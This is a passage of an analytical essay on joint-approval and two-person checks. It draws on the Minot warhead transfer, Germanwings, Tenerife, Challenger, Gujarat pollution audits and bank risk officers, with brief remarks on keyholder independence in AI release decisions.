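Adding a second signer helps a great deal, but each additional signer makes the chain worse. Ten signers together miss slightly more errors than one person who knows that nobody else will check.

The model assumes that signers weigh their effort against the harm, know how long the list is, and make independent mistakes. Real people also read out of pride, duty or fear of getting caught, which would bring the results closer to the last column. Still, some nurses in the drug-checking trial were less careful when they knew a colleague would check too. If each of five signers reads less than about 59% of the time, for whatever reason, they do worse than two who always read.

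### The Minot incident

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana without the pilots' knowledge. The Air Force was moving cruise missiles that were supposed to have dummy payloads in place of their warheads. The bomber carried two pylons, underwing racks that each held six missiles. A missile with a warhead looks the same from outside as one without, so a checker has to shine a flashlight through a small window to read the label.

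The error began with the schedule. Minot's munitions squadron replaced one of the two pylons with another whose parts were closer to expiring, according to the *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. Technicians prepared the replacement, but the slides that supervisors used as their everyday schedule still listed the original pylon, which held live warheads.

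Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, the Air Force's own inquiry, found that an officer and the section representatives signed a cover sheet each week to approve the schedule, although none of them reviewed all of it. Raaberg wrote that, from the squadron commander down, "they all assumed the other was doing their job".

Several people could still have caught the mistake before take-off:

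| Who | What they had to check | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Handling team at the storage shelter | The payload of every missile, before any other work | Removed the pylon after 22 minutes, too soon to have checked everything inside |
| Tow drivers | The payload, before hooking up the trailer | Did not check |
| Munitions control | The status of each pylon | Gave permission without looking in the database, which listed the warheads |
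| Aircraft crew chief | The payload, according to the Defense Science Board | Accepted the missiles without checking |
| Radar navigator | Every missile on both pylons | Checked one missile, on the pylon with dummy payloads |

There were other warnings. The correctly prepared pylon had two paper signs marking it as ready to ferry, while the other had none. That morning, the head of a maintenance bay told the handling section's assistant chief by phone that her shop had never prepared the second pylon, and he promised to get back to her. One schedule did not list the pylon, but the team told him it was the wrong one, and he found another that did. He never called her back. Raaberg had no doubt the bay head would have stopped the operation if he had.

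An Air Force general acknowledged in the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing record, *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), that the loaded bomber spent the night at Minot without the extra guards that nuclear weapons require. It took off at 8:40 the next morning and landed at Barksdale at 11:23, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon* (2007). The crew could not have armed or launched the missiles, but in an emergency they might have dropped them without knowing they were nuclear. The bomber stood unguarded at Barksdale for nine hours. That evening the base's handlers looked through the missiles' windows, as their checklist required, and found the warheads.

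Raaberg told senators that about 25 people had failed in some duty. Diffusion of responsibility probably explains part of this, but most of the 25 also wrongly believed that the missiles were harmless. The munitions controller testified that nobody had trained him to check a pylon's status. The Defense Science Board found that some crews did not think the instruction to "verify" a payload meant looking at it. *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons and Mistaken Shipment* (Spencer, Ludin and Nelson, 2012) says that the crew chief had no nuclear training and that no rule required him to check the payload on a flight everyone thought was non-nuclear. Several people involved refused to answer questions, so their reasons remain unclear. The handlers at Barksdale were last in the same long chain and still did their check, which suggests that habits and training matter as well as the number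 of checkers.

### The problem of many hands

Raaberg's inquiry called the handling team's failures the root cause, while the Defense Science Board's pointed to weaknesses that had built up over more than a decade. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it.

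Thompson would judge each person separately, by asking whether their act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejects two common alternatives. One blames whoever is at the top, regardless of what that person did. The other blames the organisation as a whole, which makes all its members equally guilty or excuses them all.

Officials often excuse an act by saying that someone else would have done it if they had not. Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that if this excuses one person, it excuses each of the others, and nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, assuming nobody else was ready to do the same. Joint approval makes this test easy to apply, because any one signer could have stopped the action.

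Signers are more likely to plead ignorance and say they thought the others had checked. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen the exact mistake, as long as mistakes of that kind were likely. By that standard, a signer who knows that colleagues often sign without reading has a weak excuse for relying on them.

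Defenders of collective responsibility reply that organisations are better able than their members to pay compensation and make reforms. Thompson does not object to fining organisations, but says that individuals still bear many of the consequences and have to carry out the reforms. The philosopher Philip Pettit goes further than those defenders and argues that an organisation can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, consider such conclusions hasty and attribute them mainly to a flawed method. Responsibility can also be divided without being lost, as at Minot, where one person could be held responsible for the unreturned call and another for the unread database.

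Thompson concedes that even after investigators have blamed everyone they fairly can, the harm may be far greater than the sum of the individual faults. He therefore wants organisations to name overseers whose job is to find and fix weaknesses in procedures. If the overseers neglect this, people will know whom to blame for the next failure. Overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, but these can conflict because much of that knowledge comes from friends in the organisation.

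In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) criticises the 9/11 Commission for refusing to blame individuals. The commission cited a "failure of imagination", which leaves unclear whose job should be redesigned.

### Owners, separate remits and written reasons

Giving each question a named owner makes it harder for reviewers to rely on each other. *Social Loafing* (Karau and Williams, 1993) combined 78 studies of people working alone and in groups. People generally made less effort in groups, but the difference was smaller when others could judge each person's contribution and when no one else could duplicate it. Many of the tasks were simple, such as clapping or listing ideas, so the result may not carry over fully to safety reviews.

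Separate remits also mean that only one person checks each question. If each of the five signers in the model owned a fifth of the questions and read that part carefully, they would together miss 20% of flaws, slightly more than if all five shared the whole file. With two owners for each question, they would miss about 6%. This would take almost the same total reading as sharing the whole file, so two owners per question is the better use of five people. Someone must also look for problems that fall between the remits.

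A signature is better evidence of a check if a person can't sign without doing the check. Crews once had to sign for bomber weapons by serial number each time the weapons changed hands. The Air Force dropped that practice for bombers but kept it for the warheads of ground-based missiles, and the Defense Science Board recommended restoring it for bombers. The board also recommended that the base's wing commander approve every movement outside the storage area. The three official reviews made 132 recommendations in total, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of any one. Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board* that the board later recommended fewer inspections of nuclear units, so it did not always favor more checking.

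Requiring signers to explain in writing what they examined and what worried them can help, but they should know about the requirement from the start. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments in which people were told they would have to explain their decisions. People thought more carefully if they knew this before making up their minds and did not know what the audience wanted to hear. Those who learned of it afterwards tended to defend what they had already decided.

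### Personal liability

Britain introduced its Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016, after a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had avoided blame for failures by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager, but must show that they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023, a regulator fined the former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 over a failed computer migration, because he had not done enough to make sure a supplier was ready.

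There is little good evidence on how well the regime works. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, most of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. But they were answering one of the regulators that enforce it, and the evaluation had no comparison group.

The main objection to personal liability is that it makes signers refuse too often. Suppose a signer would lose £1 million over a bad approval and gain £10,000 from a good one. It is in her interest to refuse unless she is about 99% sure the approval is good, even if the company would be right to go ahead at 90%.

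Some evidence for this comes from medicine. *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians* (Studdert et al., 2005) surveyed 824 doctors in Pennsylvania, where malpractice insurance had become very expensive. 42% said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up risky procedures or avoiding complicated patients. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared patients in the US military health system who could sue with those who could not. Hospital spending was about 5% lower for those who could not, with no measurable harm to them. So liability does raise spending, but by much less than the doctors' own accounts might suggest.

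The bias should be weaker if the penalty depends on whether signers did their work rather than on how the decision turned out. A signer who read the file, asked about the gaps and wrote down her reasons would then have little to fear from an honest mistake. In the model, a penalty that made all five signers read would cut the share of flaws they miss from 17.7% to 0.03%. Also requiring written reasons for refusals would make it harder for signers to refuse a good proposal just to protect themselves.

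## Two people in the cockpit: Germanwings and differences in rank

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can take over if the other falls ill or makes a mistake. A Germanwings flight lost that protection in 2015, when one pilot was alone at the controls. At Tenerife in 1977, three men were in the cockpit, but the captain took off even though one colleague had already corrected him and another asked whether the runway was clear.

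### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, an Airbus A320 left Barcelona for Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. The French accident investigators' account of the crash, BEA's *Final Report* (2016), relies mainly on the flight recorders. Half an hour after take-off, at 38,000 feet, the captain told the co-pilot he was leaving the cockpit. Less than 30 seconds after the door closed, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, the lowest altitude he could select.

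The captain asked to be let back into the cockpit about four minutes after he left. The aircraft was still above 25,000 feet and would fly for another six and a half minutes, but the co-pilot kept the door locked. The recorder picked up four calls on the intercom, knocking, a muffled voice asking the co-pilot to open the door, and finally violent blows against it. Air traffic controllers called eleven times and got no answer. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, and everyone on board died.

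Airlines had reinforced their cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On this aircraft, crew outside the cockpit could type in an emergency code if they thought the pilots had passed out. If nobody inside reacted within 15 seconds, the door unlocked by default for five seconds. But a conscious pilot could keep everyone out by moving a switch to "lock", which disabled the keypad for five minutes, and could repeat this when the time ran out. According to the BEA, the people who set the rules for these doors had not fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit.

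Nobody who could have grounded the co-pilot knew that he was ill. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. The co-pilot did not tell the airline, probably because he feared losing his career, and his doctors, who risked punishment under German law for breaching confidentiality, told no authority. There was another sign on the outbound flight on the day of the crash. While the captain was out of the cockpit, the co-pilot briefly selected an altitude of 100 feet several times, possibly as a rehearsal. The aircraft was already descending on a controller's instructions, so its path looked normal. It transmitted the selected altitude, but French controllers' screens did not yet show it.

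### A rule that Europe dropped and restored

Three days after the crash, the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) issued a bulletin, *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015), recommending that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or find an equivalent safeguard. A cabin attendant usually came in when a pilot went to the toilet. A European task force supported the rule that July, noting that many airlines had already used it without reporting any problems.

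Pilots' unions disliked the rule. The European Cockpit Association's position paper *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016) pointed out that such crashes are extremely rare and complained that the new measures were not based on a thorough risk assessment. Critics also worried that the rule gave more people access to the cockpit. Each swap adds movement through the door, which gives an attacker in the cabin more chances to rush it. The attendant might distract the pilot or knock a switch, and the cabin has one fewer attendant in the meantime. The attendant also needs somewhere to sit, and Claros (2016), in *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy*, noted that only some airliners have a spare cockpit seat that is easy to reach.

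EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) shows how unpopular the rule was. Individual pilots sent in 86% of the 3,784 responses, so the agency also analysed a weighted sample of 268, in which airlines, authorities and unions counted for more. In that sample, 81 considered the rule effective and appropriate, 165 did not, and 22 had no opinion. The agency warned that the answers might not represent the industry. They also measure opinion rather than risk, and many came from pilots, whom the rule treated as a possible danger.

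In July 2016, the agency let each airline decide based on its own risk assessment. Lufthansa and its sister airlines, including Germanwings, announced in April 2017 that they would drop the rule. They said their reviews had found no gain in safety, and that opening the cockpit door more often could create new risks.

EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), issued in May, again recommends having two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. The rule is still not mandatory, and a national authority can exempt an airline that documents an equally safe alternative. The recommendation excludes some flights, such as those with fewer than two cabin attendants or no spare cockpit seat. The policy is mandatory in the United States, China and Japan. EASA now says that experience in those countries, and at European airlines that kept the rule voluntarily, shows that any risks the rule adds do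 not outweigh the risk of a pilot being locked out.

The new bulletin mainly addresses pilots who collapse. In February 2024, a Lufthansa co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was out of the cockpit, and the aircraft flew for about ten minutes with only the autopilot in control. An attendant in the spare seat could have opened the door at once. The rule handles this case much more easily than Germanwings, because an unconscious pilot does not resist.

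### What the second person could have done

On the Germanwings flight, an attendant in the cockpit would probably have helped most by opening the door. A handle on the inside released it mechanically, and the captain would have had several minutes to stop the descent. The BEA also suggests that another person's presence might have interrupted the narrowed thinking common in people about to kill themselves. But the co-pilot might have attacked the attendant, and earlier cases show that even a second pilot cannot always prevent a crash. Most of the earlier cases in the table come from the BEA's list of flights on which a crew member acted deliberately, may have done so, or was mentally disturbed.

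| Flight | Who could intervene | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Japan Airlines, 1982 | Co-pilot, at the controls | Pulled back while the captain pushed forward with both hands, just before landing; 24 died |
| Royal Air Maroc, 1994 | Co-pilot, in the cockpit | Could not counter the captain's actions; 44 died |
| EgyptAir, 1999 | Captain, who came back during the dive | Tried to pull up while the relief co-pilot pushed down; 217 died |
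| JetBlue, 2012 | First officer, in the cockpit | Brought in an off-duty captain after the disturbed captain walked out, and landed safely |
| LAM Mozambique, 2013 | Co-pilot, outside the door | Apparently could not get back in; 33 died |
| flydubai, 2026 | Captain, in the cockpit | Opened the door while under attack; passengers and crew overpowered the co-pilot |

Investigators could not establish why the EgyptAir co-pilot acted as he did. The flydubai attack took place on 30 September 2026, on a flight to Israel with 182 people aboard. The co-pilot attacked the captain with the cockpit's emergency axe, and the aircraft lost about 17,000 feet in a minute, as Al-Monitor reported in *UAE investigators say flydubai co-pilot was planning 'terrorist act'* (2026). The captain could let other people in to help him. Fortune's *FlyDubai co-pilot used cockpit’s crash axe to try seizing control of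 flight* (2026) cites unnamed officials who said Oman had earlier barred the co-pilot from flying over suspected extremist views. One diplomat said the checks before flydubai hired him seemed to focus on criminal convictions. As with Germanwings, the worrying information apparently did not reach the people who decided whether the co-pilot should fly.

A second person's presence alone is a weak check. The Germanwings co-pilot changed the selected altitude in one second, and an attendant might not have noticed or known what the number meant. Under the 2026 bulletin, the second person's tasks are to operate the door, avoid distracting the pilot and raise the alarm, but nobody expects an attendant to judge the flying. An attendant would not have met the US Air Force's standard for a second person in nuclear work.

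Relying on a second pilot can also weaken the checks on the first. Regulators accept a risk of roughly 1% a year that a pilot will suddenly become incapacitated, because they assume that the other pilot can take over. The BEA argues that this assumption fails if the ill pilot is trying to crash the aircraft. It suggests a target of 0.01% for mental disorders that could lead to this, but admits that doctors may not be able to reach it.

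### When the junior pilot sees the mistake

Two trained pilots are a much better check on ordinary mistakes. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) describes a three-year study which found that current cockpit technology could not replace a second pilot's cross-checking. But cross-checking works only if the pilot who notices an error says so, even to someone more senior. The difference in rank or standing that makes a junior person slow to contradict a senior one is called an authority gradient.

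In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), the US National Transportation Safety Board examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. The captain was flying in more than 80% of them. In 31 of the 37 (84%), a crew member failed to monitor or challenge someone else's error.

Captains and first officers usually take turns flying. If each flies half the time, these accidents were more than four times as likely per flight when the captain was at the controls. Rank is one plausible reason, since a captain can correct a first officer more comfortably than a first officer can correct a captain. But captains also tend to take the harder landings, which would raise their share of accidents even if first officers spoke up freely. The study is also weak evidence of how often challenges work, because it covered only accidents,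 and there is usually no accident when a first officer catches the captain's mistake in time.

A simulator experiment gives more direct evidence. In *Study of Simulated Airline Pilot Incapacitation*, Harper, Kidera and Cullen (1971) had captains secretly pretend to become subtly incapacitated during a landing approach in bad weather. About a quarter of the flights hit the ground because the first officer did not take over. Some of these first officers may not have realised anything was wrong, but they all had working instruments.

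Getting first officers to speak up more can matter more than getting them to notice more errors. Suppose a first officer notices 90% of a captain's serious errors but insists on correcting only half of those. The pair then fails to correct 55% of the errors. If the first officer noticed every error but still insisted on correcting only half, the figure would fall only to 50%. If they still noticed 90% but insisted on correcting 90% of those, it would fall to 19%.

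### Tenerife, 1977

On 27 March 1977, a bomb explosion closed the airport on Gran Canaria, and many flights diverted to the small airport of Los Rodeos on Tenerife. Two of them were Boeing 747s, one from KLM and one from Pan Am. Parked aircraft blocked the taxiway, so both 747s had to taxi along the runway in thick fog before departure. The KLM aircraft turned round at the far end and lined up for take-off while the Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway, its crew looking for their exit.

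The KLM captain, Jacob Veldhuyzen van Zanten, was the airline's chief 747 instructor. About two months earlier, he had tested his first officer, Klaas Meurs, for a qualification on the 747. When the captain began to move the throttles forward, Meurs told him they did not yet have clearance from air traffic control. The captain stopped and told him to ask for it.

The controller then read out the route the aircraft should follow after take-off, which was not permission to take off. While Meurs was repeating the route back, the captain released the brakes and announced that they were going. Meurs did not object this time, and ended his message with words to the effect that they were now at take-off. The controller told the KLM crew to stand by, but Pan Am's crew warned at the same moment that they were still on the runway, and the two transmissions drowned each other out in the KLM cockpit.

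The flight engineer, Willem Schreuder, later heard Pan Am's crew promise to report when they had left the runway. He asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was still there. The captain answered firmly that it was clear, and Schreuder said no more. About 15 seconds later the two aircraft collided, killing 583 people, more than in any other aviation accident.

The usual explanation, that Meurs and Schreuder deferred to a famous captain, is plausible, particularly for Meurs. He had just corrected the captain once and would have had to do so again within a minute, with the aircraft already moving. But nobody could ask them, since everyone aboard the KLM aircraft died. Meurs may instead have thought that they had permission to take off, because the route message contained the word "take-off". Dutch investigators put more weight on the confusing radio messages than their Spanish colleagues did. If the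 two pilots misunderstood the same message, Meurs needed clearer wording rather than more courage. Controllers and pilots now avoid the word "take-off" except when giving, repeating or cancelling permission to take off.

Schreuder's question is the stronger evidence of a problem with rank. He had evidence against the take-off and mentioned it, but he phrased it as a question, which the captain could dismiss with a short answer.

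### Crew resource management

Airlines developed crew resource management to improve such exchanges. It trains crews to communicate, share work and make decisions. Calls for it grew after a United Airlines flight ran out of fuel and crashed near Portland, Oregon, in December 1978, killing ten people. The captain was preoccupied with a landing-gear problem, and his colleagues mentioned the fuel but did not get him to act. The US safety board then recommended training captains to use their crews' advice and other crew members to be more assertive. United started its programme in 1981.

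One common method gives a junior pilot four increasingly direct ways to raise a concern: probe, alert, challenge and emergency. At Tenerife, Schreuder used only a probe, asking whether the other aircraft was clear. An alert would have been a statement that Pan Am had not reported leaving the runway. A challenge could have been telling the captain to stop until the tower confirmed that the runway was clear. At the emergency step, a crew member acts, for example by closing the throttles. With 15 seconds left, Schreuder would have had to skip steps, and crews practise in simulators partly to be able to do that.

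Airlines also script routine challenges. If the speed or rate of descent goes outside a set limit, the monitoring pilot must say so in fixed words, and the flying pilot must give a fixed reply. The call is less of a personal criticism because the procedure requires it whoever is flying. Under some airlines' rules, the monitoring pilot takes control if the other does not respond properly to two challenges. Many airlines also let either pilot call off a landing, and the other must comply without arguing. Under this halt-by-any rule, the first officer does not have to persuade the captain.

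These rules make speaking up an obligation, so a first officer can be at fault for staying silent. A first officer who only had permission to object would have to weigh the danger against the embarrassment of being wrong. The captain's behavior matters just as much. Captains make the next challenge easier when they ask for doubts before the flight and thank a colleague for a false alarm.

### How well the training works

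There is fairly good evidence that the training changes how crews behave. *Team Training in the Skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of it. Crews generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved more as the trainers wanted, but the review could not establish whether it made flying safer. *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a smaller effect on knowledge. It also lacked the evidence to judge the effect on accidents.

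Accidents are so rare that it is hard to tell from them whether the training works. An airline that makes 500,000 flights a year and has one serious accident per million flights would expect five in ten years. If the training halved the risk, the airline would expect two or three, and chance alone could easily produce a difference that small. Pooling many airlines gives larger numbers, but over the same decades they also bought better simulators, more reliable engines and systems that warn of approaching ground, so nobody can say how much of the fall in accidents came from the training.

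One individual success came in 1989, when an engine failure destroyed the hydraulic systems of a United DC-10. The crew steered with the remaining engines, helped by an off-duty instructor who came forward from the cabin. Of the 296 people aboard, 184 survived the crash landing in Sioux City, Iowa, and Captain Alfred Haynes gave much of the credit to this training. The case is better evidence for pooling a crew's skills than for challenging a captain, since nobody needed to overrule Haynes.

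Other organisations could copy the scripts most easily where people have agreed on limits in advance. A first officer can point to an altimeter, but a junior reviewer who thinks an AI model is too dangerous to release may have only their own judgement to set against a senior colleague's. Escalating wording would help the reviewer be heard, but it would not show who was right. If the company had already decided which test result rules out a release, the reviewer would only need to report the result.

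## Keyholders who answer to the same superior

Rank can also matter when neither keyholder outranks the other. If one person can promote or dismiss both of them, both may vote as that person wishes, and the second signature is then arguably not an independent check.

### A model of shared pressure

Suppose a chief executive can dismiss both keyholders, the head of research and the head of safety. Half the time, the chief executive wants a proposal approved so badly that both approve it regardless of its merits. The rest of the time, each keyholder judges independently and wrongly approves 10% of bad proposals.

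If half of bad proposals come with pressure to approve, one inside keyholder approves 55% of them (all of those with pressure and a tenth of the others). Two inside keyholders approve 50.5%, because the second helps only when there is no pressure. Adding more insiders cannot bring the figure below 50%. If the second keyholder is instead an outsider who feels no pressure and approves 10% of bad proposals, the pair approves 5.5%.

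| How often pressure decides the inside votes | One inside key | Two inside keys | One inside and one outside key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% of the time | 19% | 10.9% | 1.9% |
| 50% of the time | 55% | 50.5% | 5.5% |
| 90% of the time | 91% | 90.1% | 9.1% |

The second insider adds so little protection because the pressure reaches both keyholders at once. If it reached each of them independently, half the time, two insiders would approve about 30% of bad proposals. Insiders may also resist the pressure. If it raised each insider's false approval rate only to 50%, two insiders would approve 13% of bad proposals, and an insider paired with an outsider would approve 3%.

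An outsider can be a worse judge than the insiders and still be a better second keyholder, provided pressure determines enough of the insiders' votes. When it determines half of them, an outsider would have to approve about 92% of bad proposals to be as weak a check as a second insider. If it determined only 1%, an outsider who approved 20% of bad proposals would be slightly worse than a second insider. A pair that includes an outsider also refuses more good proposals. If pressure determines half the insiders' votes and every keyholder who judges freely refuses 10% of good proposals, two insiders refuse 9.5% and the mixed pair refuses 14.5%.

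In the model, the chief executive pushes as hard for bad proposals as for good ones. A chief executive who pushed only for good proposals would do no harm, and one who always pushed for caution would cause false refusals instead.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission, traced the loss to the failure of the O-rings, the seals meant to keep hot gas from leaking through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket.

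A shuttle flight needed approval at four levels. Contractors certified their parts in writing to NASA's project managers, who certified them to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager. Jesse Moore, an associate administrator at NASA headquarters, chaired the final review. Morton Thiokol, the booster contractor, dealt with project managers from the Marshall Space Flight Center.

On 27 January, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. This alarmed Thiokol's engineers in Utah, because cold stiffens O-rings and makes them seal more slowly. On the coldest earlier launch, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C), more soot had leaked past them than on any other flight. The engineers explained this to Marshall's managers in a conference call that evening. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the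 O-rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch either.

At that point Thiokol could in effect veto the launch. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, argued that the data did not justify a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch. Soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C), which weakened the engineers' case, and Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest for a delay, had no figures to show how much the cold added to the danger.

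Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the break lasted about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager there, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting, using photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw they were not getting through. Four managers then decided among themselves. By Boisjoly's account, Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

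Lund changed his answer. When the call resumed, Kilminster said that Thiokol now recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Kilminster signed the recommendation and faxed it to NASA.

Two Thiokol vice presidents refused to approve the launch during the call, and both approved it after a private talk with the same superior. They had no new test results, although the managers discussed older tests in which damaged O-rings had still sealed. Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to prove it was ready to fly, but that night its managers tried and failed to prove that the booster would fail.

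The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mason said that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him, and both he and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the engineering. The timing favours the commission's view, though nobody can be sure what the managers were thinking. If the commission was right, the pressure came partly from a customer, who can influence two keyholders as much as a boss can but doesn't appear on their organisation chart.

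Aldrich and Moore could still have stopped the launch, but neither knew that Thiokol had objected. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, was on the call and decided not to tell Aldrich, although a colleague had suggested telling him. Later that night, Mulloy spoke to Aldrich about the ships that would collect the boosters from the sea but did not mention the O-rings.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

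Nobody can rerun the Challenger decision with a vice president whom Mason could not influence, but researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat were able to change who chose and paid the auditors of industrial plants. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe this two-year experiment with 473 plants in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Plants likely to pollute heavily had to have an audit every year, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

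For about half the plants, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new arrangement cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements, and they reported more pollution at plants that had not hired them. So the improvement did not come simply from finding more honest auditors.

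The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), mainly because the dirtiest plants cut their water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, perhaps because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above them. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, so that a few extreme plants had less effect on the average, the drop shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

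The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that independence from the plant was not enough to make auditors fully accurate. The auditors were also not keyholders. They supplied evidence to a regulator that could punish a plant, so the result is stronger evidence about who should supply the facts than about who should hold a veto.

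India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national audit rules that also call for random assignment of auditors and bar those with a financial interest in the project. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits assigned by the project's owner. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

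### Risk officers in banks

A bank's chief risk officer is supposed to keep executives and traders from taking dangerous risks, even when those risks could raise their bonuses. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored 72 US bank holding companies on how much standing this officer had. A company scored higher if its risk officer was a senior executive and was paid a lot relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and had an independent director with experience in finance.

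Ellul and Yerramilli compared the scores with each company's average share price fall on its worst 5% of trading days. Between 1995 and 2010, that fall averaged 4.7%. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a fall of about 4.1% to 4.4% instead, which is 5.4% to 13.2% smaller, depending on the method. Companies with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis also had a smaller share of bad loans during it.

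This evidence is observational. A cautious bank may take fewer risks and also give its risk officer more standing, without one causing the other. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference in culture, but a bank that had recently become more cautious could still have changed both at once. Their further tests suggest this is not the whole explanation, though they admit the effects of a bank's caution and its risk officer's standing are very hard to separate. The score also measures rank and pay rather than independence. If the chief executive sets the risk officer's pay, a large salary may increase the chief executive's influence over the officer.

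The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later allowed a cleaner test. It required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that had already made them or were too small for the law to apply. Among banks near the size thresholds, neither change reduced risk, and there was weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased it.

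The two findings are compatible if some banks appoint powerless risk managers merely to satisfy supervisors, a possibility that Ellul and Yerramilli raised. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite a study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, which found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008. That study comes closer to testing the common-superior problem, but it is also observational.

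### What makes a key independent

An organisation can judge a keyholder's independence by asking who appoints, pays and can remove them, who supplies their evidence, and who else will hear of a refusal. The table applies these questions to Lund and to the auditors in Gujarat, counting an unfavourable audit report as a refusal.

| Test | Lund at Thiokol | Auditor hired by the plant | Auditor in the experiment |
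|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | Thiokol | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays them? | Thiokol, which had NASA as a major customer | The plant | A central pool |
| Who can remove them? | Thiokol | The plant, by hiring another firm, or the regulator | The regulator |
| Who supplies the evidence? | Thiokol's engineers | The auditor, perhaps without measuring everything | The auditor, with a fifth of the readings repeated |
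| Who hears of a refusal? | Marshall's managers, who did not tell Aldrich | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator |

The power to remove a keyholder probably matters more than the power to appoint one, because the threat of removal lasts as long as the keyholder has the job. A head of safety chosen by the chief executive could still refuse a release fairly freely if they had a fixed term that only the board could end early. That protection is weaker if the chief executive also sets the head of safety's bonus or decides who sits on the board.

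If a refusal goes only to people who want an approval, they can get it reversed before anyone else finds out. A rule could require every refusal to go straight to the final decision-maker, even if the keyholder later withdraws it. Under that rule, Aldrich and Moore would have received Lund's first recommendation as well as Kilminster's fax.

Almost any two keyholders share a superior at some level. This is a problem when the superior wants a particular approval and can pressure both keyholders in time to get it. A shared superior matters much less for an execution check, such as the one performed by missile crews, who all serve under the same president. Two bodies with nobody above them can also lack independence if the same people sit on both, as with OpenAI's overlapping boards.

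### What outsiders may not know

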